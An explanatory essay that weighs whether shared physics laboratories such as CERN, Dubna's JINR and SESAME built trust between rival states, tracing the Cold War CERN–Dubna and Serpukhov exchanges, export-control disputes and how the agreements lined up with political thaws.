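# CERN, Dubna and SESAME as evidence that shared science builds trust between rivals

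## What does it mean to say that a shared laboratory builds trust?

CERN near Geneva, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna near Moscow, and SESAME in Jordan are physics laboratories that several governments own jointly. At all three, scientists from states that were hostile to each other, or had recently been at war, have worked on the same machines. French and German physicists shared CERN from 1954, Soviet physicists worked there through much of the Cold War, and SESAME's members today include both Iran and Israel. Scientists and diplomats often cite these laboratories as evidence that shared science eases hostility between states, and some writers on artificial intelligence now use them to argue for a joint AI laboratory that would include the United States and China.

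The argument has supporters on both sides of the present break between Russia and the West. In January 2026 Robbert Dijkgraaf, a mathematical physicist, former Dutch science minister and president-elect of the International Science Council, wrote that scientific collaborations last for decades rather than electoral cycles, "building trust that survives political volatility". His essay, *The fight to keep science global* (2026), appeared in APS News, the American Physical Society's magazine. JINR's *History*, on the institute's website, ends with the claim that 70 years of success "prove that science brings nations together". The same history includes the departures of Albania in 1961 and China in 1965.

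### The laboratories

Twelve European states set up CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, in 1954. Its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, sends protons in opposite directions round a 27-kilometre ring and collides them inside giant detectors, where physicists study what matter consists of. CERN now has 25 member states, which contributed 1.2 billion Swiss francs in 2025 and paid most of the cost of the collider. According to a July 2026 essay in The National by the physicist who became SESAME's president in 2008, 7,866 visiting scientists, or users, come from the member states and 4,532 from 58 other countries, which help to pay for the detectors. Only 91 of CERN's 2,769 permanent staff are research physicists, so visitors do most of the physics. A visitor's access can depend on an agreement between CERN and a government.

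Eleven socialist states founded JINR in 1956, partly in answer to CERN. The Soviet Union supplied the site and the first two accelerators. One of these, a proton machine, reached 10 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of particle energy) and held the world record for almost three years. The institute later made its name by synthesising superheavy elements. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, it had eighteen member states, including Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Cuba and North Korea. Egypt joined in 2019. The other members mattered even when Moscow dominated. JINR blames the Albanian and Chinese withdrawals for slowing the upgrade of its older accelerator, which dragged on into the 1980s.

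The Institute for High Energy Physics (IHEP), at Protvino near Serpukhov, hosted some of the best-known East–West experiments and is easy to confuse with JINR. It was a Soviet national laboratory with no member states. A state committee for atomic energy controlled it from 1963, and its proton accelerator reached a record energy of 76 GeV in 1967. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, 2025) describes how foreigners came to IHEP through separate agreements, and how France and CERN shipped equipment there in return for a share in the experiments.

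SESAME (Synchrotron-light for Experimental Science and Applications in the Middle East) opened in Allan, Jordan, in 2017. It is a light source, not a particle collider. Electrons circulate in a ring 133 metres in circumference and give off intense X-rays as magnets bend their path. Visiting teams use the X-rays to examine anything from viruses to archaeological finds. About fifty such light sources exist, but this one is unusual because its owners are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. It has 69 staff and 2,315 registered users, 1,893 of them from the eight members. The yearly budget is $6.6 million, and the members usually pay only a fraction of it. European governments and the EU gave money and equipment for construction, and an EU-funded solar plant has saved the laboratory $22.6 million in electricity costs since 2019. SESAME's former president says it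 could not run without that plant, so outside funding helps keep the rivals' shared laboratory running.

### Why physics

The usual explanation for shared laboratories is cost. Dijkgraaf writes that no single nation can afford the next generation of accelerators and telescopes, and the countries that founded CERN already faced this problem in the 1950s. The superpowers could build accelerators alone. The Soviet Union built the Serpukhov machine by itself, and in 1972 the United States reached 200 GeV with its own machine in Illinois. But the energy record passed from Dubna to CERN, and later to Serpukhov and to Illinois, so a physicist who wanted the highest energies had to keep crossing borders. Physicists drew up plans for a single world accelerator under joint management, but no government built it.

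Secrecy mattered at least as much. Particle physicists publish their results, so a rival who takes part in an experiment learns little that he could not read later, and nobody expected the results to yield weapons. Dijkgraaf writes that when European governments wanted access to American nuclear expertise in the years before CERN, Washington steered them towards particle physics, which rebuilt European science and kept weapons technology separate. The separation was never complete. JINR took over formerly classified military facilities, and the Soviet ministry in charge of atomic weapons drafted the proposal for it. When CERN was equipping Serpukhov, the United States refused to let a laser be sent there. Hof and colleagues add that governments used exchanges to show off their superiority, and at times to spy on a partner's research.

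### Science diplomacy

Science diplomacy is the use of scientific cooperation or advice to serve foreign policy, or of diplomacy to make scientific cooperation possible. The usual division into three kinds comes from *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010), which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote after a meeting with the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Science in diplomacy* is scientific advice to foreign policy makers; the standard example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *Diplomacy for science* is government work that lets scientists cooperate, such as negotiating the treaty behind a large machine. *Science for diplomacy* is cooperation that aims to improve relations between countries, and *New frontiers* gives CERN as its example of an institution.

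The same report gives the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's own machine, as an example of diplomacy for science. The label fits because governments helped physicists. The physicists may then have helped governments in return, but that needs separate evidence. In *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), the Royal Society and AAAS conceded that people confuse the three categories and that some activities fit more than one. The two organisations replaced the categories with "science impacting diplomacy" and "diplomacy impacting science".

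The two bodies also became much less optimistic. In 2010 they had written that scientific values were "the same the world over" and could help build trust between nations. By 2025 they said it was false to assume that international facilities could rise above geopolitics, citing CERN's break with Russia among their examples, and they thought Cold War precedents were less relevant to a period of hot wars. They also observed that science can itself cause rivalry. For example, the United States and China left AI and semiconductors out of their renewed science and technology agreement. Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025), in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?*, argued that the two bodies' new scheme still oversimplifies the realities of power and politics.

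Neither scheme is detailed enough for judging CERN or SESAME. "Improving relations" can mean that two physicists share a night shift or that two governments sign a treaty. Within a few paragraphs, Dijkgraaf's essay makes four different claims, about Israelis and Palestinians working side by side, trust that lasts, neutral ground for East–West dialogue, and France and Germany as equal partners.

### Four claims and what would test them

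The *contact claim* is that shared facilities keep scientists of rival states working together, even in crises. It is the easiest claim to check, because laboratories keep lists of users, members and agreements. The evidence supports it if scientists from both sides keep using the machine, and officials from both sides keep attending the council, while their governments are in open conflict. Expulsions, lapsed agreements and absences from the council count against it. Calm years are weak evidence either way. The lists can mislead, because a registered user may never have visited and a member may not be paying. Iran, for example, is still a member of SESAME but owes it $10.5 million in regular contributions because sanctions have blocked its payments.

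The *personal trust claim* is that people who work together across a conflict come to trust one another. The National's essayist illustrates it with a story he heard from a Pakistani physicist. A group of Pakistani technicians did not want to join a CERN collaboration because Israelis were in it. The physicist insisted, and after a few weeks they told him that the Israeli technicians were skilled and "nice guys". The story is secondhand, and it shows respect and liking, whereas trust also requires a readiness to rely on someone who could do one harm. Better evidence would be a survey of the same people before and after, alongside colleagues who stayed at home, or an act that carried a risk, such as handing over unpublished data or vouching for a colleague to suspicious officials. It would seriously weaken the claim if people worked the same shifts and went home with their views unchanged,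 and weaken it somewhat if they made an exception for one colleague but kept their opinion of everyone else on the other side.

Under the *channel claim*, scientific contacts give hostile governments a route for information or negotiation that they would otherwise lack. Evidence for this claim has to come from governments. It would show that an official received a message through a scientist, could not have got it from an embassy or an intelligence service, and used it. The Royal Society's 2010 report describes something close. Cold War meetings between national academies openly allowed both sides to report back to their political leaders. In the 1980s the American and Soviet academies ran parallel committees on arms control, which are reputed to have laid the groundwork for talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. But those committees met to discuss weapons and had no accelerator, so their success,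 if they had any, is weak evidence of what physicists at Dubna or Geneva could pass on.

The *relations claim*, that shared science improves relations between the states themselves, is the largest. Good evidence for it would be a change in how governments treat each other (a treaty, a lifted threat, an exchange of ambassadors) that came after the cooperation, and some sign in the officials' own records that the cooperation played a part. The claim fails if relations stay as bad as those between similar rivals that share no science, or if they improved before the cooperation.

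A laboratory can achieve one of these without achieving the others. People can stay in contact for decades and remain merely polite. A channel does not require affection, since a minister who wants to send a message only needs a courier whom the other side will receive. Two colleagues may trust each other completely without having any way to reach a minister or wanting to.

### Three obstacles to judging them

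Cooperation may follow a political thaw instead of causing it. In 1974 CERN's managers put off renewing their agreements with the East to wait for the outcome of the European security conference, which ended at Helsinki the next year. The Royal Society's 2010 report lists science agreements among the ways governments *symbolise* improving relations, and notes that the first bilateral treaty between the United States and Libya was a scientific one, signed in 2004 after Libya had given up its weapons programmes. A laboratory may still have helped to sustain a thaw that came first, but that is a smaller claim and needs its own evidence.

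When CERN first sent staff to Dubna, in 1961, it invited applications, and the two researchers who went had presumably wanted to. People who volunteer to spend six months on the other side of the Iron Curtain are likely to think well of the other side already, so their friendly memories are weak evidence of what the visit changed. The Pakistani technicians are better evidence than most such anecdotes because they had not chosen whom they would work with.

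The third difficulty has no full remedy, because nobody can observe the Cold War without CERN or the Middle East without SESAME. Some of the contact would probably have happened anyway. When the first three physicists from Dubna arrived in Geneva in 1960, scientists from both blocs had already been meeting at the Pugwash conferences for three years to discuss nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow had a general exchange agreement. Dijkgraaf correctly stresses that CERN joined France and Germany before the European Economic Community existed, but the two had been partners in the European Coal and Steel Community since 1952. Researchers can reduce the difficulty a little by studying rivals who had no shared laboratory, what changes between two countries after a laboratory ends a link, or, best of all, papers in which officials explain their actions.

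### Who does the praising

Most of the published praise comes from people who founded these laboratories, ran them or speak for them. Eliezer Rabinovici, whose *From dreams to beams* (2023) tells SESAME's story as a journey in science diplomacy, is one of the laboratory's founders. The essay in The National is by a former president, JINR's history comes from JINR itself, and Dijkgraaf is about to lead a body that exists to promote international science. In *Just Needham to Nixon?* (2020), the historians Turchetti, Adamson and three colleagues found that promoters of science diplomacy across the field had used its past mainly to advocate for it, and that the resulting accounts were often "hagiographic".

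None of this makes the insiders wrong, since they know the numbers and saw events firsthand. But they need money and members, they meet only the scientists who came, and a friendship between enemies appeals more to donors than a year without one. Their testimony is most credible when it goes against their interest. There is little reason to doubt SESAME's former president when he writes that members often pay only part of their dues and that 69 staff are not enough, but his claim that professional respect breeds tolerance would be more convincing from someone else.

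Studies by outsiders are fewer and less enthusiastic. Charlotte Rungius, a researcher at the German Centre for Higher Education and Science Research, studied SESAME for S4D4C, a European research project on science diplomacy. The project's summary, *SESAME* (2019), says that politicians did not initiate the laboratory, but that its founding narrative is certainly political. Rungius found that some people saw the public story of bridge-building as a political agenda at odds with the laboratory's scientific aims. She advised putting the science first, because advertising peace-making too openly might lead people to stage political conflicts at the laboratory.

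## How did CERN and Dubna come to exchange scientists during the Cold War?

In 1951 Soviet physicists had almost no contact with colleagues in the West. After a Soviet medical delegation to the United States was accused in 1947 of trading state secrets, the Soviet authorities made foreign travel so cumbersome that permission to attend a conference nearly always came too late. But by July 1960 three physicists from Dubna were working in Geneva. In *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, Silva Neto and Kojevnikov (2024) trace the change to Stalin's death in March 1953, after which his successors adopted a policy of "peaceful coexistence" that kept the military standoff but allowed open competition with the capitalist world in science and culture.

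Soviet nuclear physicists were among the first to benefit, although their work was the most secret in the country. Having built the bomb, they used their standing with the country's leaders to ask for foreign contacts. The American government was also rethinking secrecy, because Soviet bomb tests had shown that it did not work. In December 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a plan to share civilian nuclear technology while keeping weapons secret, and in August 1955 the United Nations held a large conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union sent a huge delegation, including leading physicists who had only just emerged from strict secrecy. One of them, Dmitry Blokhintsev, caused a sensation by describing the world's first nuclear power station, which he had built at Obninsk.

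CERN was in the same city and about a year old. According to CERN's archive pages, the first informal contacts between its scientists and Soviet ones "probably" took place at the conference. William Owen Lock, a British physicist who later ran CERN's exchanges with the East, thought these conversations laid the foundation for the later collaboration.

### A rival institute, planned for exchange

According to a memoir by the head of the Soviet civilian atomic energy administration, cited by Hof and colleagues, the Soviet delegation informally proposed joining CERN, and CERN's scientists turned the idea down. The refusal may not have been political. CERN's convention did not restrict membership to Europe, but its Council had stopped admitting new members for at least two years to finish setting up the laboratory. The refusal looked worse from Moscow because physicists from France and Yugoslavia,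 both CERN members, were meanwhile inviting Poland to consider joining, which fed suspicions of an attempt to split the Eastern bloc.

On 4 November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the ministry responsible for atomic weapons, argued against joining CERN in a top-secret memorandum to the party's Central Committee. He claimed that the American administration had orchestrated its creation and would make "extensive use" of its results without being a member. He also doubted that paying for materials and facilities would guarantee the socialist countries access if there were "possible complications", implying that Switzerland might not stay neutral.

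His first suspicion had some basis. The American physicist Isidor Rabi had raised the idea of a European laboratory at a UNESCO meeting in 1950, and he had endorsed a report on how science could advance American aims abroad, including the containment of communism. But "orchestrated" was too strong, because proposals had been circulating since 1948.

Vannikov proposed a separate Eastern institute instead. Once it existed, he wrote, it could sign an agreement with CERN to exchange data and let each laboratory's employees work at the other. The Soviet plan therefore included an exchange with CERN from the start, even though the planners wanted their own institute because they distrusted CERN. They wanted contact with Western physicists without depending on Western goodwill. Silva Neto and Kojevnikov give a friendlier account, in which Soviet scientists heard about CERN in Geneva and proposed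 a socialist counterpart. The two accounts are compatible, because the ministry could want control even if the physicists wanted colleagues.

In January 1956 the Central Committee agreed to invite twelve countries to join an Eastern institute. In memoranda to their Communist parties, officials warned of American influence over CERN, but they left the warning out when writing to Yugoslavia, a CERN member. They assured every party that an Eastern institute would not mean isolation, because its powerful accelerator would give them a secure basis for working with the West. That March, ten of the countries met the Soviet Union in Moscow: Albania, Bulgaria, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, North Korea, Poland and Romania. India and Yugoslavia sent nobody. The delegates voted to drop "Eastern" from the institute's name and proposed "International", which they thought would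 make it easier for other states to join. The Central Committee settled on "Joint", and on 26 March 1956 the eleven states signed the agreement that founded JINR.

The Soviet Union contributed 47 per cent of the Dubna institute's budget and China 20 per cent, while the smaller members paid between 1 and 7 per cent each. Blokhintsev became the first director, with vice-directors from Poland and Czechoslovakia. According to the CERN Courier, CERN's magazine, the institute's charter was "very similar to the CERN convention".

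French physicists reached Dubna before most of the institute's own members. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist whom the French government had dismissed as head of its atomic energy programme in 1950, was one of the first foreigners to work there, when the site was still secret and under military control. In February 1956 Irène Joliot-Curie, his wife and fellow physicist, asked to send someone from her Paris laboratory. Soviet authorities at every level agreed, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences paid the visitor's salary for a year. JINR and France then agreed to exchange physicists and accelerator experts for short visits. Hof and colleagues argue that historians have overlooked this Franco-Soviet link, which set the pace for the exchanges that followed. But it began between political friends, so it is weak evidence of how rivals come to cooperate.

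### Three visitors in July 1960

The first proposal to CERN closely resembled the French arrangement. Marian Danysz, JINR's Polish vice-director, visited Geneva towards the end of 1957. According to *Collaboration CERN-JINR (Dubna) and CERN-USSR 1955-1975* (Lock, 1975), he suggested to CERN's Director-General, Cornelis Bakker, that the two laboratories might usefully exchange physicists and accelerator experts for short visits. Little came of the idea for more than a year. Hof and colleagues attribute the delay to CERN's decision to concentrate on completing its Proton Synchrotron, the machine that would make it a leading laboratory.

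On 4 February 1959 Nikolai Bogolubov, a theoretical physicist at JINR, wrote to Bakker to raise the idea of exchanging scientists again. By then Soviet leaders were showing off the institute. A photograph in JINR's weekly newspaper, *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*, shows the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at the institute with the Soviet foreign minister on 24 February. Bakker replied to Bogolubov on 5 March that he was strongly in favour in principle. He held an informal meeting on international cooperation in September, consulted the member states, and told CERN's Council on 1 December that all the delegations supported exchanges "provided they were reciprocal". The Council approved the draft proposal the next day.

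A week earlier the Proton Synchrotron had broken Dubna's energy record. The Soviet physicist S. Ya. Nikitin had given John Adams, who was in charge of the machine, a bottle of vodka to drink when that happened, according to an article in the JINR weekly, *From Geneva, with love (to science)* (2024). The new machine also made it easier for CERN to reciprocate, because it previously had nothing as powerful to offer in return for time at Dubna.

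In June 1960 Adams, now acting Director-General, told Blokhintsev that the Swiss government would grant visas. Three JINR physicists came to CERN in July for six months to work at the accelerators and on theory. According to Lock, CERN's first party, two physicists and an accelerator expert, went to Dubna seven months later. CERN called for applications in August 1961, and two more researchers went to Dubna for six months. Later visitors brought their families and had to know basic Russian. They worked on theory, data handling, nuclear physics and the instruments that record particle tracks. From 1963 CERN also sponsored visits to Dubna by scientists from its member states.

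These exchanges involved very few people, and the governments risked little. They mainly helped the directors of the two laboratories get to know each other. In 1966 Bogolubov, who had become JINR's director, proposed a small seminar on the future of the field, and Bernard Gregory, CERN's new Director-General, accepted. The seminar met in Riga in June 1967 without any Americans. Nine participants came from CERN and its member states, 18 from JINR and its member states, and eight from Soviet institutes.

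### The Serpukhov agreement

Cooperation grew much larger when the Soviet Union could offer Western Europeans an accelerator they could not get at home. The machine, at IHEP, the Soviet national laboratory near Serpukhov, was to have more than twice the energy of CERN's. In the summer of 1964, during a conference at Dubna, CERN's Director-General, Victor Weisskopf, discussed a possible collaboration with IHEP's director, Anatoly Logunov, on a boat trip on the Volga. Logunov and many of IHEP's other leading staff had come from JINR. In January 1965 IHEP's vice-director visited Geneva and took a particular interest in a device that CERN had first operated a month before.

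France signed first, in June 1966, when President de Gaulle's broader agreement with Moscow on science and technology gave French physicists access to the Serpukhov machine. In return, France built a giant detector called Mirabelle and sent it to the Soviet Union in pieces. Mirabelle was a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which passing particles leave trails of bubbles that cameras photograph. Soviet builders put up a "French village" at Protvino for more than a hundred researchers and family members.

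CERN signed its own agreement on 4 July 1967 with the Soviet State Committee for the Utilization of Atomic Energy, which controlled IHEP. CERN agreed to design, build, install and start up two pieces of equipment for IHEP's accelerator. One was a fast ejection system, which sends the circulating protons out of the ring in a short burst and onto an external target. The other was a radio-frequency separator, which uses rapidly alternating fields to pick out one kind of particle from the mixture produced when protons hit a target. It could select kaons, for example (short-lived particles about half as heavy as a proton), and keep unwanted particles out of bubble-chamber pictures. In exchange, joint teams from Western Europe and the Soviet Union could run electronics experiments at the accelerator and share the bubble-chamber film. A committee of six scientists from each side supervised the work.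 The agreement was to last five years from the day the CERN equipment first worked satisfactorily.

The Soviet side had the better bargaining position, and Hof and colleagues write that CERN made economic concessions to get the agreement. Bryan Montague, who led CERN's work on the separator, had argued in November 1965 that Serpukhov could take CERN's physicists into the energy range of the planned American 200 GeV accelerator before that machine started. But Gilberto Bernardini, an Italian member of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, called the undertaking "of a political rather than scientific nature" and said he would find it hard to persuade his government to invest a large sum if the physics return was doubtful.

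The dates partly support his doubts. The ejection system first sent protons to an external target in February 1972, and the American accelerator in Illinois reached 200 GeV on 1 March. By the time the whole separated beam ran that summer, Serpukhov no longer held the energy record. CERN got more of what Montague had wanted from smaller experiments that did not need to wait for the new beam. The first measured how readily particles interact at energies beyond CERN's reach. The group shipped its equipment from Geneva in July 1968 and flew most of it home a year later. Its work continued through the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968.

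JINR's physicists also used the new machine heavily. In January 1968 Andronik Petrosyants, chairman of the State Committee, told JINR's members that scientists from every member state could work there. Logunov estimated that JINR eventually carried out about a third of all experiments at the accelerator, according to *JINR - IHEP cooperation* (Volodko and Sychkov, 2023), a history by two of the institute's staff. Much of the film from these experiments went to institutes in the member states, where groups that could not have run such experiments themselves analysed it.

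### Getting the equipment past export controls

Western governments tried to stop this kind of shipment through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which worked from a secret address in Paris and oversaw restrictions on manufactured goods going to the Eastern bloc. Its main worry was that Soviet engineers would take Western products apart and learn to copy them. Western European governments had to accept the controls to receive Marshall Plan aid, but many disliked losing the trade.

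CERN's location in Switzerland helped, because the country had a reputation for ignoring embargoes and its officials interpreted their own rules generously. As early as 1948, they treated only unprocessed goods as subject to an export ban. When CERN sent material to Soviet laboratories, it only had to make its own declaration of the contents.

The remaining difficulty was components that CERN had bought elsewhere. Its managers sorted the equipment for Serpukhov into Swiss goods, foreign goods that had entered Switzerland freely, and foreign goods that had entered with restrictions, then worked with Swiss officials on the two foreign groups. A list from April 1969 has 22 commercial components from France, Sweden, West Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. CERN asked the governments concerned for re-export licences, and the European ones agreed quickly. For a shipment to Dubna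 in 1970, CERN argued instead that foreign parts made up only a small fraction of the equipment's value, because most of it came from CERN's own development and assembly work. The Swiss trade representative who handled the case concluded that a licence for a single shipment "should be readily available".

When the United States refused to release a laser, the staff at Serpukhov had to find a replacement, but the project continued. A dispute over computers was more serious. Panoutsopoulos, in *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War*, describes how computers from the British manufacturer ICL, intended for Serpukhov, caused friction between London and Washington that drew in CoCom and the CIA. Large computers have many uses outside particle physics, and Britain had a commercial interest in selling them, so calling them "scientific equipment" was less convincing than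 it was for a particle separator.

Both sides moved the equipment discreetly at first, but stopped hiding the shipments once they saw their value as publicity. The CERN Courier put a huge Antonov 22 cargo plane at Geneva airport on its cover in April 1970, and a loaded Soviet lorry on another cover the next year.

These episodes suggest that cooperation between physicists depended on political decisions. Officials in several countries had to judge each shipment harmless, and most were willing to do so, partly because they already resented American rules.

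### Why people had to travel with the machines

Sending the separator alone would not have been much use, because it was new even to CERN and much of what its builders knew about setting it up and running it was not in any manual. Mixed teams therefore assembled and tested the equipment in Geneva between 1967 and 1971, so that Soviet specialists could learn the methods before anything was shipped. In January 1970 Gregory wrote to Logunov that Soviet physicists had to be at CERN to understand how to operate the apparatus.

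Many of the engineers and technicians from Geneva then moved to Protvino to help with the installation, and at one point about 100 people from CERN were living there, including wives and children. The agreement therefore gave Soviet engineers practical training from the people who had built the equipment, which export controls were designed to prevent. Western governments tolerated it because they saw little military use in separating kaons.

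Far more scientists were now being exchanged than in 1960. According to Lock, an average of about 50 Soviet scientists a year came to CERN between 1968 and 1975, on short and long visits, and about 90 a year went to the Soviet Union from CERN and its member states. Smaller Eastern countries did much less well. In 1972 CERN's managers allocated just 1 per cent of the personnel budget to visitors from Eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union.

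Lock also reported that visas and travel had become routine because the administrators on both sides knew each other. He wrote that "many personal friendships" had resulted, which some people valued as highly as the physics. Lock had helped to run the exchange and was writing for fellow physicists, so his remark about friendship is weaker evidence than his remark about visas, which describes a practical change that anyone applying for a permit would have noticed.

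### What each side wanted

The East–West exchange of the 1960s owed a good deal to a quarrel between France and the United States. De Gaulle wanted France to be independent of the Americans, and cooperation with Moscow was a way to show it. He disagreed with Washington over NATO and the Vietnam War, and the Americans had tightened visa rules for French physicists. In May 1965 Weisskopf complained of a "little cold war between France and the USA" that was damaging scientific collaboration. French delegates to CERN's Council, above all Francis Perrin, the head of France's atomic energy programme, pushed the laboratory to follow France in cooperating with the Soviet Union.

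CERN's managers valued the exchange because access to Serpukhov gave their physicists higher energies, and because being the main partner of the Soviet laboratories made CERN look independent of Washington and open to the world. Yves Goldschmidt-Clermont, the Belgian physicist who oversaw the practical side of the exchange, considered its diplomatic and institutional benefits at least as valuable as the scientific results. American officials had refused him entry to the United States in 1950 because they suspected him of Communist connections, but later quietly relented.

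The Soviet government saw its accelerators as showing that socialism could lead in advanced science, and saw the foreign physicists who came to use them as confirmation. Soviet physicists also needed equipment. They had the most powerful accelerator in the world, but some of the best instruments for it were in Western Europe, so they traded access to the machine for access to instruments, with several partners at once.

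Weisskopf and others also sincerely hoped that physicists could improve relations between their countries, and Bernardini's comment about the agreement's political nature partly expressed that hope. But the terms of the 1967 agreement did not depend on it, because each party could have accepted them while thinking badly of the other, as long as it expected the equipment and access to be provided.

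### The American exchange of 1970

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a general agreement on exchanges in 1958, and their scientists followed with a memorandum in 1959, but little came of either in high-energy physics. Both governments insisted that exchanges balance specialist for specialist. Crises such as the downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 interrupted contacts, and the existing American laboratories had classified areas where Soviet guests were unwelcome.

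American physicists kept trying. In 1966 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a joint search for massive particles at Serpukhov, but the Soviets already had better offers from France and CERN, and their interest faded. In 1967 Seaborg sent Petrosyants a plan worded much like CERN's agreement. It called for mixed teams and for American equipment that Soviet specialists would help develop before it was shipped to Serpukhov. The talks stalled again in 1968.

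The new National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, later named Fermilab, made an exchange more attractive to both sides. It did no classified work, and its 200 GeV machine would soon exceed Serpukhov's energy. Seaborg's officials wanted experience at Serpukhov's energies to help plan the new laboratory, and Soviet physicists wanted access to the Illinois machine once it ran. In 1970 six Americans spent six months at Serpukhov. On 30 November that year the two governments signed a five-year agreement under which seven Soviet scientists would go to Illinois with their families for a year, seven Americans would work at IHEP, and both sides would supply equipment.

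Technology also went west under this agreement. The Soviet team brought a jet target, a thin stream of hydrogen gas that the circulating protons cross repeatedly. JINR's physicists had developed it for an experiment at Serpukhov in 1968. According to Volodko and Sychkov, they were the first in the world to use one.

Hof and colleagues call the motive "American jealousy". They argue that American policymakers saw cooperation largely as a way to keep their scientific lead, and feared losing it to Western Europe more than to the Soviet Union. Their best evidence is that in May 1970 Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, proposed to his Soviet counterparts a joint study group on the next generation of accelerators that would exclude the Europeans. CERN was planning a 300 GeV machine, and Handler was annoyed that Soviet and European physicists had been holding seminars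 on the future of the field without Americans. When Weisskopf heard of the plan, he blamed "Russian insistence on bilateral action", not knowing that an American had proposed it. In June 1971 Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, rejected the two-party group, which kept his physicists on good terms with both Western partners.

"Jealousy" may overstate the American motive. Hof and colleagues write that Americans were first invited to the seminars in 1971, but Lock records that the meeting at Tbilisi in September 1969 already included Americans. A University of Illinois group also reached Serpukhov through CERN, as part of the second joint experiment there, for which equipment left Geneva in July 1969. Handler's letters show that one influential official resented Europe's position, but the wish to use a more powerful accelerator explains much of the remaining American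 interest.

In the early 1970s CERN was building its own larger machine, which would reach 400 GeV, and Soviet physicists now wanted access to Geneva more than CERN's physicists wanted access to Serpukhov. This time CERN's managers asked the Soviet side for money and equipment. A new protocol, signed on 10 July 1975, opened the machine to Soviet teams but allowed them only one joint electronics experiment at CERN at a time. JINR's physicists needed no such protocol to propose experiments there. Lock presumed this was because CERN and JINR both counted as international organisations, whereas IHEP answered to a Soviet state committee.

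## Did East–West physics ease the Cold War or follow its thaws?

CERN's protocol of July 1975 came three weeks before the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki accords, the high point of détente. Most of the earlier agreements also fell close to a political thaw. CERN approved its exchange with Dubna soon after the United States and the Soviet Union had signed their first exchange accord, and France and CERN went to Serpukhov while de Gaulle was courting Moscow. The timing would look much the same whether physicists helped to bring the two sides together, as admirers of the laboratories infer from it, or politicians moved first and then let physicists travel.

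The order of events helps to separate the two explanations, and so does any sign that scientists were waiting for permission.

| Date | Physics | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–59 | JINR proposes exchanges in late 1957; CERN's Council approves them in December 1959 | The superpowers sign an exchange accord in 1958 and a memorandum for scientists in 1959 |
| 1960 | The first Dubna physicists reach Geneva in July | Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane in May |
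| 1966–67 | France signs for Serpukhov in June 1966, CERN in July 1967 | De Gaulle visits Moscow in June 1966 |
| 1970 | The superpowers agree in November to exchange teams between Serpukhov and Illinois | Strategic arms talks are a year old; Nixon visits Moscow in May 1972 |
| 1975 | CERN opens its new accelerator to Soviet teams in July | Brezhnev and Nixon sign a cooperation accord in 1973; the Helsinki summit ends on 1 August 1975 |
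| 1983 | CERN's Council extends the exchange in June; five more Soviet institutes take part | Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March; Soviet negotiators leave the Geneva arms talks in November |

### Who moved first

Soviet scientists' contact with foreign colleagues rose and fell with politics long before CERN existed. Silva Neto and Kojevnikov trace the pattern back to 1920, when the Bolshevik government sent a delegation to Europe to obtain scientific literature and instruments and restore academic ties. The government still lacked international recognition, so in that case science came before diplomacy. Contacts then grew alongside official relations and peaked around 1930. They began to decline in 1933, after the Nazis took power in Germany, although the United States recognised the Soviet government that year. By 1938 fear of war, purges and spy mania had stopped even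 private letters abroad. Some exchanges resumed during the wartime alliance and stopped again in the early Cold War.

The clearest case of cooperation following a thaw is the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of measurements planned for 1957–58. The organisers invited the Soviet Union in September 1952 and repeated the invitation over the following months, but senior figures at the Soviet Academy of Sciences seem to have been reluctant to take a position while Stalin was alive. In the week he died, the Academy's president indicated that the country would join. The invitation and the scientists were the same, so the change of leader is the obvious explanation.

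The timing of the CERN–Dubna exchange is less conclusive. JINR's proposal in late 1957 came slightly before the superpowers' 1958 accord, but more than two years after the Geneva atomic conference and four years after Soviet policy changed. CERN was slow to reply partly because its Proton Synchrotron was unfinished. The exchange did pass an early test when its first three visitors arrived in Geneva two months after the U-2 incident.

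CERN's Director-General formally proposed collaboration at Serpukhov in December 1965, six months before de Gaulle went to Moscow. But the French government signed the first agreement, as part of a wider political package that also covered space research and colour television. According to Hof and colleagues, the European correspondent of the journal Science called it a lesson in "how to use cooperation in science and technology as a tool of diplomacy".

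The American exchange of 1970 is the best case for physics moving first, but the thaw had recently begun, so the exchange did not start it. Arthur Liberman was a young member of the American team that spent the winter at Serpukhov, working with Russians, Uzbeks, Poles and a Romanian. In *Cold War particle-physics collaborations*, a letter to Physics Today, Liberman (2020) points out that the experiment took place "a full two years" before Nixon met Brezhnev in Moscow, which a recent history of scientific cooperation treats as the start of détente. But American and Soviet delegations had already opened talks on limiting strategic weapons in November 1969, and Liberman himself describes the experiment as being in the spirit of détente.

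By 1972 officials were publicly linking physics to diplomacy. CERN and IHEP inaugurated their collaboration at Serpukhov on 8 June, shortly after Nixon's visit, and the Soviet official in charge of civilian atomic energy drew a parallel between the two events. A year later Brezhnev and Nixon included accelerators in their own accord, which provided for each country's physicists to use the other's machines and for possible joint facilities. CERN's staff were somewhat alarmed, because the accord suggested that the superpowers might cooperate without Europe.

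### Waiting for Helsinki

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which opened in 1973, negotiated over borders, trade, human contacts and human rights. CERN's agreements with the East were due for renewal during the talks. In 1974 CERN's managers wrote in an internal report that the outcome would affect how much scientific engagement with the East would be permissible, and they put off their decisions. Hof and colleagues conclude that CERN's choices of partner were "a barometer of the political climate".

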